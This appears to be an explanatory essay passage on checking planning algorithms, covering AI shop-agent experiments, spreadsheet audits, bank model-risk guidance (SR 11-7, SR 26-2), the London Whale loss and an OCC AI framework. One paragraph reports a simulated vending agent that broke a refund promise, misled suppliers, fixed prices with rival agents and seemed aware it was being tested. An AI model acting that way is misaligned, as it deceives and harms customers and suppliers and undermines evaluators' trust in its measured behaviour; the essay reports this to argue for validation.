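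In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models mostly avoided loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also changed the model and the tools, so the improvement cannot all be due to checking. A second agent acting as chief executive helped much less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, probably because it ran on the same kind of model as the shop agent and shared its weaknesses. The shop agent was also about to agree to a contract for future deliveries of onions when an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

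Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and manages vending machines for a year. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the best model in November 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, so these amounts no longer indicate what agents can earn.

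How Opus 4.6 earned the money is more relevant to planning. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, misled suppliers about competing offers and, in a version with rival agents, arranged to fix prices. Some of its messages suggested it knew it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real shop. But an organisation that compared the two models only by final balance would have chosen the newer one without learning about any of this.

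### Testing the argument

Cases like these are a poor guide to how often planning algorithms fail, because people study and report failures far more than routine successes. Caulkins and colleagues make this point about a website that collects news stories of spreadsheet disasters. If a million organisations use spreadsheets and one in 10,000 has a disaster that reaches the news, there will be 100 stories, although the risk to any one organisation is very small.

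There is some evidence on the other side. Croll (2012), in *Spreadsheets and Long Term Corporate Survival*, compared large British companies that had bought or asked about spreadsheet tools in the 1990s with others that had not. The first group was significantly more likely to still be trading in 2012. Croll had owned the firm that sold the tools, the samples were small, and well-run companies may buy more software. Still, the result gives no sign that error-prone tools usually ruin the companies that use them.

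Human planners also make mistakes, so even an algorithm with many errors may be better than they are. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts clearly did better in only a small minority of studies. Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata (2022), in *Managing New Technology*, find good evidence that algorithms can make organisations more efficient, but consider the methods for managing the risks much less developed. An organisation that abandoned every unchecked algorithm would often get worse plans.

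The word "unverified" does not quite fit these cases either, because Zillow, Moody's and Epic had all tested their models, and the health-risk score predicted costs well. But the models had not been checked in their actual use: Zillow's on homes whose owners accept its offers, Moody's on the new kind of mortgage, Epic's on another hospital's patients, and the health-risk score on the people who need care. The failures therefore support the case for validation more than the case for testing in general. It is also impossible to tell from them how much riskier an unchecked algorithm is than a checked one, because none of these studies provides error rates for similar algorithms with and without validation.

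The argument depends partly on the claim that unverified planning algorithms are often wrong. The spreadsheet audits support this strongly if "wrong" means containing at least one error, but only weakly if it means leading to a seriously bad plan. Estimates of how many spreadsheets have errors that serious range from about 5% to 91%. Spreadsheets are also a doubtful guide to learned models, which fail more from bad proxies and changed conditions than from mistyped formulas.

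The other claim is that errors last longer when nobody looks for them. Suppose people have a 2% chance each month of noticing a certain error in ordinary use, so that it lasts 50 months on average. A monthly check that finds such errors half the time raises the monthly chance of discovery to 51% and cuts the average to about two months. If the error costs the same amount every month, the check prevents about 96% of the loss, even though it doesn't stop the error from occurring.

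The cases fit this pattern, and they also suggest what determines how long an error lasts:

| System | Machine learning? | How long the problem lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Yes | Months | The company's own losses |
| Moody's subprime model | No | About a year or more | Mortgage defaults |
| MiDAS | No | Nearly two years | Complaints and lawsuits |
| Health-risk score | Yes | Years | Outside researchers |
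| Epic sepsis model | Yes | Years | Researchers at a hospital |
| The nonprofit's worksheet | No | Several years | Not reported |

Zillow quickly noticed the errors in its estimates because it lost its own money and could compare each estimate with a sale price within months. The hospital had no such signal, because its records did not distinguish patients who went without extra care from those who did not need it, and the predicted costs kept matching the actual costs. In Michigan, the agency even gained money from the penalties, so nothing in its accounts suggested a fault.

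Six cases cannot establish a general rule, and no study here compares how long errors last with and without checks. Still, the second claim has better support than the first, because it requires only that checks sometimes catch errors that ordinary use seldom reveals. Adverse side effects often go unnoticed in ordinary use because the people harmed are usually outside the organisation and may never appear in its records.

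## Validating a planning model in the way banks do

American bank regulators have tried for decades to make banks look for errors in their models before the errors cause losses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published broader guidance called SR 11-7. It covered many planning algorithms, since banks use models to decide whom to lend to, how to value investments and how much capital to hold. In April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance.

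### Model risk

Model risk is the chance that decisions based on a model will cause harm. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the main text of SR 11-7, traces it to errors in the model or to the use of a sound model for a purpose that does not suit it. The hospital score that predicted costs accurately but missed sick patients is an example of such misuse.

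Banks call the search for both problems "validation", so for them the term includes verification. The regulators also wanted banks to consider their models together, because several can fail at once if they share data or assumptions. If the grocery chain's ordering, pricing and staffing models all use the same faulty sales records, comparing them with each other might not expose the fault.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

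Reviewers first assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its theory, data and assumptions suit its purpose. They question any proxies, change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, and try extreme values to find where the model fails. At the grocery chain, a reviewer would ask whether recorded sales are a fair substitute for demand.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the input data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval, and they compare the outputs with those of another model. They also study overrides, cases where someone rejects the model's output. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. The remaining part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened.

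These checks achieve little if the reviewers cannot or will not object. The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should generally have no stake in whether a model passes, and they need to understand the mathematics and the business. They also need enough authority to make managers act on their findings. The regulators were wary of relying on a model's own users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

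Under SR 11-7, banks were not to use a model with significant deficiencies until they had fixed it, except under very tight limits. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced the full text, also called for a review of each model at least once a year.

### Back-testing the grocery chain's forecasts

A back-test compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period the developers did not use to build it. Banks often apply it to value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only 5% or 1% of days. The grocery chain can do the same with demand. Suppose its network forecasts the 95th percentile of weekly demand for bottled water, which demand should exceed in only 5% of weeks. Over 100 weeks, demand exceeds the forecast 12 times.

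If the forecasts were right and the weeks independent, the probability of 12 or more such weeks would be

Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 12 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k weeks out of 100. The sum is about 0.4%.

This is not the probability that the network is right, which depends partly on how confident the validator was before the test. Twelve such weeks are about 35 times as likely at a true rate of 10% as at 5%. A validator who was 90% confident in the forecasts, and thought a 10% rate was the only alternative, should now be about 20% confident. She should be less worried if she tested 250 products and bottled water was the worst, since chance alone would produce about one result this bad among them.

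The test works for bottled water because bottled water rarely sells out, so its recorded sales are close to demand. Salads often sell out, so their recorded sales leave out the excess demand that the test is meant to detect.

The validator's next job is to find the cause. The 2011 guidance distinguishes a missing factor, some other error in the model's design, and chance. It also recommends looking for clusters and checking other percentiles, such as the median, which demand should exceed in half of all weeks. If demand follows a bell curve, the results might point to one of these explanations:

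| Finding | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the 12 weeks are among the 20 hottest | The network has no information about the weather | Add weather forecasts as an input |
| Demand exceeds the median forecast in about 68 weeks | All the forecasts are too low | Raise them |
| Demand exceeds the median forecast in about 50 weeks | The forecast range is too narrow | Widen it by about 40% |
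| There is no pattern, and new data show a rate near 5% | Chance | Keep the network and continue monitoring |

Suppose she finds the pattern in the first row. If the 12 weeks fell at random, nine or more would be among the 20 hottest about once in 70,000 times. In the other 80 weeks, demand exceeded the forecast three times, close to the expected four.

The 0.4% figure is also doubtful because hot weeks tend to come together. If each hot spell lasted four weeks and determined the result for all four, the 100 weeks would give only 25 independent trials. Three or more bad spells out of 25 would occur about 13% of the time even if the true rate were 5%. But the clustering is itself a problem, because the chain could run short of water for a month at a time.

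The validator should report the fault to someone who can restrict the network's use. Until the developers fix it, a hand-written rule could order extra water when hot weather is forecast. Once a version with weather data has passed its own review, it should forecast the same weeks as the old version and replace it only if it does better. Half a year of new data would not be enough to show which is better, because at the same rates, demand would exceed the old version's forecast about three times in 26 weeks and a correct version's about once. The validator therefore also needs to compare other percentiles and other stores.

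A back-test can miss faults too. If the chain investigated only when demand exceeded the forecast in ten or more of 100 weeks, it would wrongly flag a sound network about 3% of the time and miss a network with a true exceedance rate of 10% about 45% of the time.

The test does not detect most side effects. A network that always forecast enormous demand would never be too low, so it would pass, but the chain might fill its warehouses with unsold stock. The validator can catch this by also treating too few excesses as a failure, since a correct network has only a 0.6% chance of having none in 100 weeks. But the harm often comes from what the chain does with the forecasts, which the test does not cover. Even with perfect forecasts of salad demand, the chain could place orders that make farm workers pick on Sundays.

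### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had risk models, people who reviewed them and a regulator supervising it when it lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The loss came from trades by its Chief Investment Office in London, known as the London Whale trades because of their size. Senator Carl Levin, who led an investigation, summarised the findings in a letter to regulators, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013). The face value of the portfolio's bets on companies' creditworthiness grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

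Early that year, the bank introduced a new VaR model that halved the portfolio's calculated risk overnight (Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*). Demos, an advocacy group, accuses the bank of rushing the model into use to stop the old one's warnings, without first running the two side by side for several months. Internal reviewers had noted that the staff's spreadsheet calculations of VaR were prone to error, but the bank never automated them.

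One of those spreadsheets contained a wrong formula that lowered the VaR, according to Treasury & Risk (2013), which cited the bank's own inquiry. The formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. The bank withdrew the model in May 2012.

Another model gave a much better warning. It estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, with 99% confidence. At the end of February, its estimate for the Chief Investment Office reached $6.3 billion, up more than 300% in under seven weeks. A senior risk manager there called the result "garbage". The bank's head of quantitative research defended it, but the trading continued until 23 March. Levin argued that the warning came in time to prevent the largest trades, which the traders made in the second half of March.

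The bank had the competence that effective challenge requires, since it produced the right warning, but the people who believed the warning did not have enough influence to stop the trades. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), the Senate investigators also criticised the OCC, the bank's outside supervisor, for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly.

### Whether validation reduces losses

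The London Whale case suggests that validation could have saved JPMorgan a great deal of money. Checking the spreadsheet's formula against a few hand calculations would probably have found the error. Running the old and new models side by side would have made reviewers explain why the new one showed half as much risk. But the bank might still have ignored the findings, as it ignored the $6.3 billion estimate.

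That estimate was also less accurate than it looks. It described a severe year, whereas markets were fairly calm, and the traders added to the portfolio after the bank calculated the estimate. Its close match with the final loss was therefore partly luck. One correct warning also cannot show how often such models raise false alarms.

Regulators expected all the banks they supervised to follow SR 11-7, with simpler checks at small ones, so it was difficult to compare losses at similar banks with and without validation. The new guidance may make a comparison possible if banks below its size threshold now validate less. But large and small banks differ in many other ways, and serious losses are so rare that it could take many years to see clearly whether validation reduces them.

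### The new guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but it lets banks decide how thoroughly to check each model. It replaces the annual review with a schedule that depends on the model. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, although a bank with an urgent need may use it before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

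The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it if they rely heavily on complex models. The guidance is explicitly non-binding, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

SR 26-2 is narrower than SR 11-7 in two ways that affect planning algorithms. It excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, whereas SR 11-7 warned that spreadsheets used for estimates were particularly prone to model risk. JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet would still be covered because it applied statistical theory, but many ordinary budgets would not. SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. It still covers other kinds of machine learning,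 so it would apply to a bank's equivalent of the grocery chain's forecasting network but not of the chain's purchasing agent.

The definition of model risk also changed. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, notes that the 2011 definition included poor strategic decisions and damage to a bank's reputation, while the new one mentions only "adverse financial consequences". CRA advises banks to keep considering other harms, since an unfair lending model can lead to legal penalties. The new definition does not easily cover harm to customers that costs the bank nothing, and the old one did not give it prominence either.

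### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its bank examiners to use when they review generative and agentic AI. It calls these systems "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that uses the term for what the government previously called artificial intelligence. The name does not mean that the systems are more intelligent than people.

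The OCC groups 16 areas of control under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The technology's sophistication matters less. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how banks might put this into practice. Before releasing an agent and after any major change, a bank may record what the agent is for, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it. Depending on the use, a person either approves each action in advance or watches the agent and can intervene. Banks may monitor rare events that could do serious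 harm as well as average performance. They may also adapt validation for systems that give different answers to the same question or that a supplier keeps updating.

Under this approach, the grocery chain might spot-check the emails its purchasing agent drafts but require approval for every change to an order. It could relax that rule for small orders that are easy to cancel.

The framework does not require banks to do any of this. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it even to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, because it describes what an examiner may ask about.

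### For and against the exclusion

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion soon after SR 26-2 appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new kinds of AI may need a different approach. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) lists features of generative AI that strain banks' usual methods, including its ability to accept almost any instruction, its opacity, and its dependence on outside suppliers.

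Waiting also has drawbacks. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, says outdated rules delay tools for detecting fraud and defending against hackers (FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*). Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework and that failing to use models is itself a risk.

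The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 did not fit language models but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement. Under the old system, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can spread through the whole process with no one clearly responsible. CRA also notes that agents often contain traditional models, which makes it hard to tell where the exclusion begins.

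CRA reports that Britain and Canada, by contrast, include AI in their guidance on model risk, and that Canada treats almost any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that American examiners already have some of the tools they need.

The exclusion is easiest to justify for specific tests. A back-test needs a forecast and an outcome, and an agent that negotiates with suppliers may provide neither. A validator also cannot fully review the design of another company's language model. But effective challenge does not depend on the technology. A bank can give an independent person the authority to stop an agent without knowing how to calculate its error rate, so the regulators could have kept that principle for all systems without specifying the tests. The OCC's framework partly addresses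 this by including independent challenge among its controls, but it comes from only one of the three regulators and sets no requirements.

### What other organisations could copy

The cheapest practice to copy, and perhaps the most useful, is to keep a list of every model the organisation uses, with its purpose, its owner and the decisions that depend on it. Managers can then rank the models by how much harm a mistake could do. The list should include important spreadsheets, even though SR 26-2 leaves out simple ones.

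For the highest-ranked models, someone outside the team that built them should review the design, run back-tests and study overrides. A small company without specialists could have two departments review each other's models, or hire an outside reviewer for the most important ones. Companies that buy the same software could share the cost of examining it, as CRA suggests for small banks, but each would still need to test the software on its own data.

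Reviewers need the power to delay a release. A simple estimate shows why:

expected saving = P(serious error) × P(reviewer finds it) × P(managers act) × loss avoided.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious error that would cost $500,000, a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it, and managers act on 80% of findings. The expected saving from a review is $40,000. If a specialist costs $100,000 a year and can review ten models a year, each review costs $10,000 and is clearly worthwhile. If managers act on only 10% of findings, the expected saving falls to $5,000 and the review loses money. The same review would also be a poor investment for a spreadsheet whose errors could cost at most $20,000, so it is enough for a colleague to check the formulas.

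Delay may cost more than the reviewer's salary. If the new ordering system would save the chain $20,000 a week, a six-week review costs $120,000 in lost savings. The chain can reduce this by reviewing the system while the developers are still building it, or by using it in a few stores under tight limits until the review is complete.

Organisations that copy the banks' methods should add a check for harm to outsiders, because bank guidance focuses on the bank's own losses. At the grocery chain, a reviewer could make half-hour calls to all 40 supplier farms in only 20 hours.
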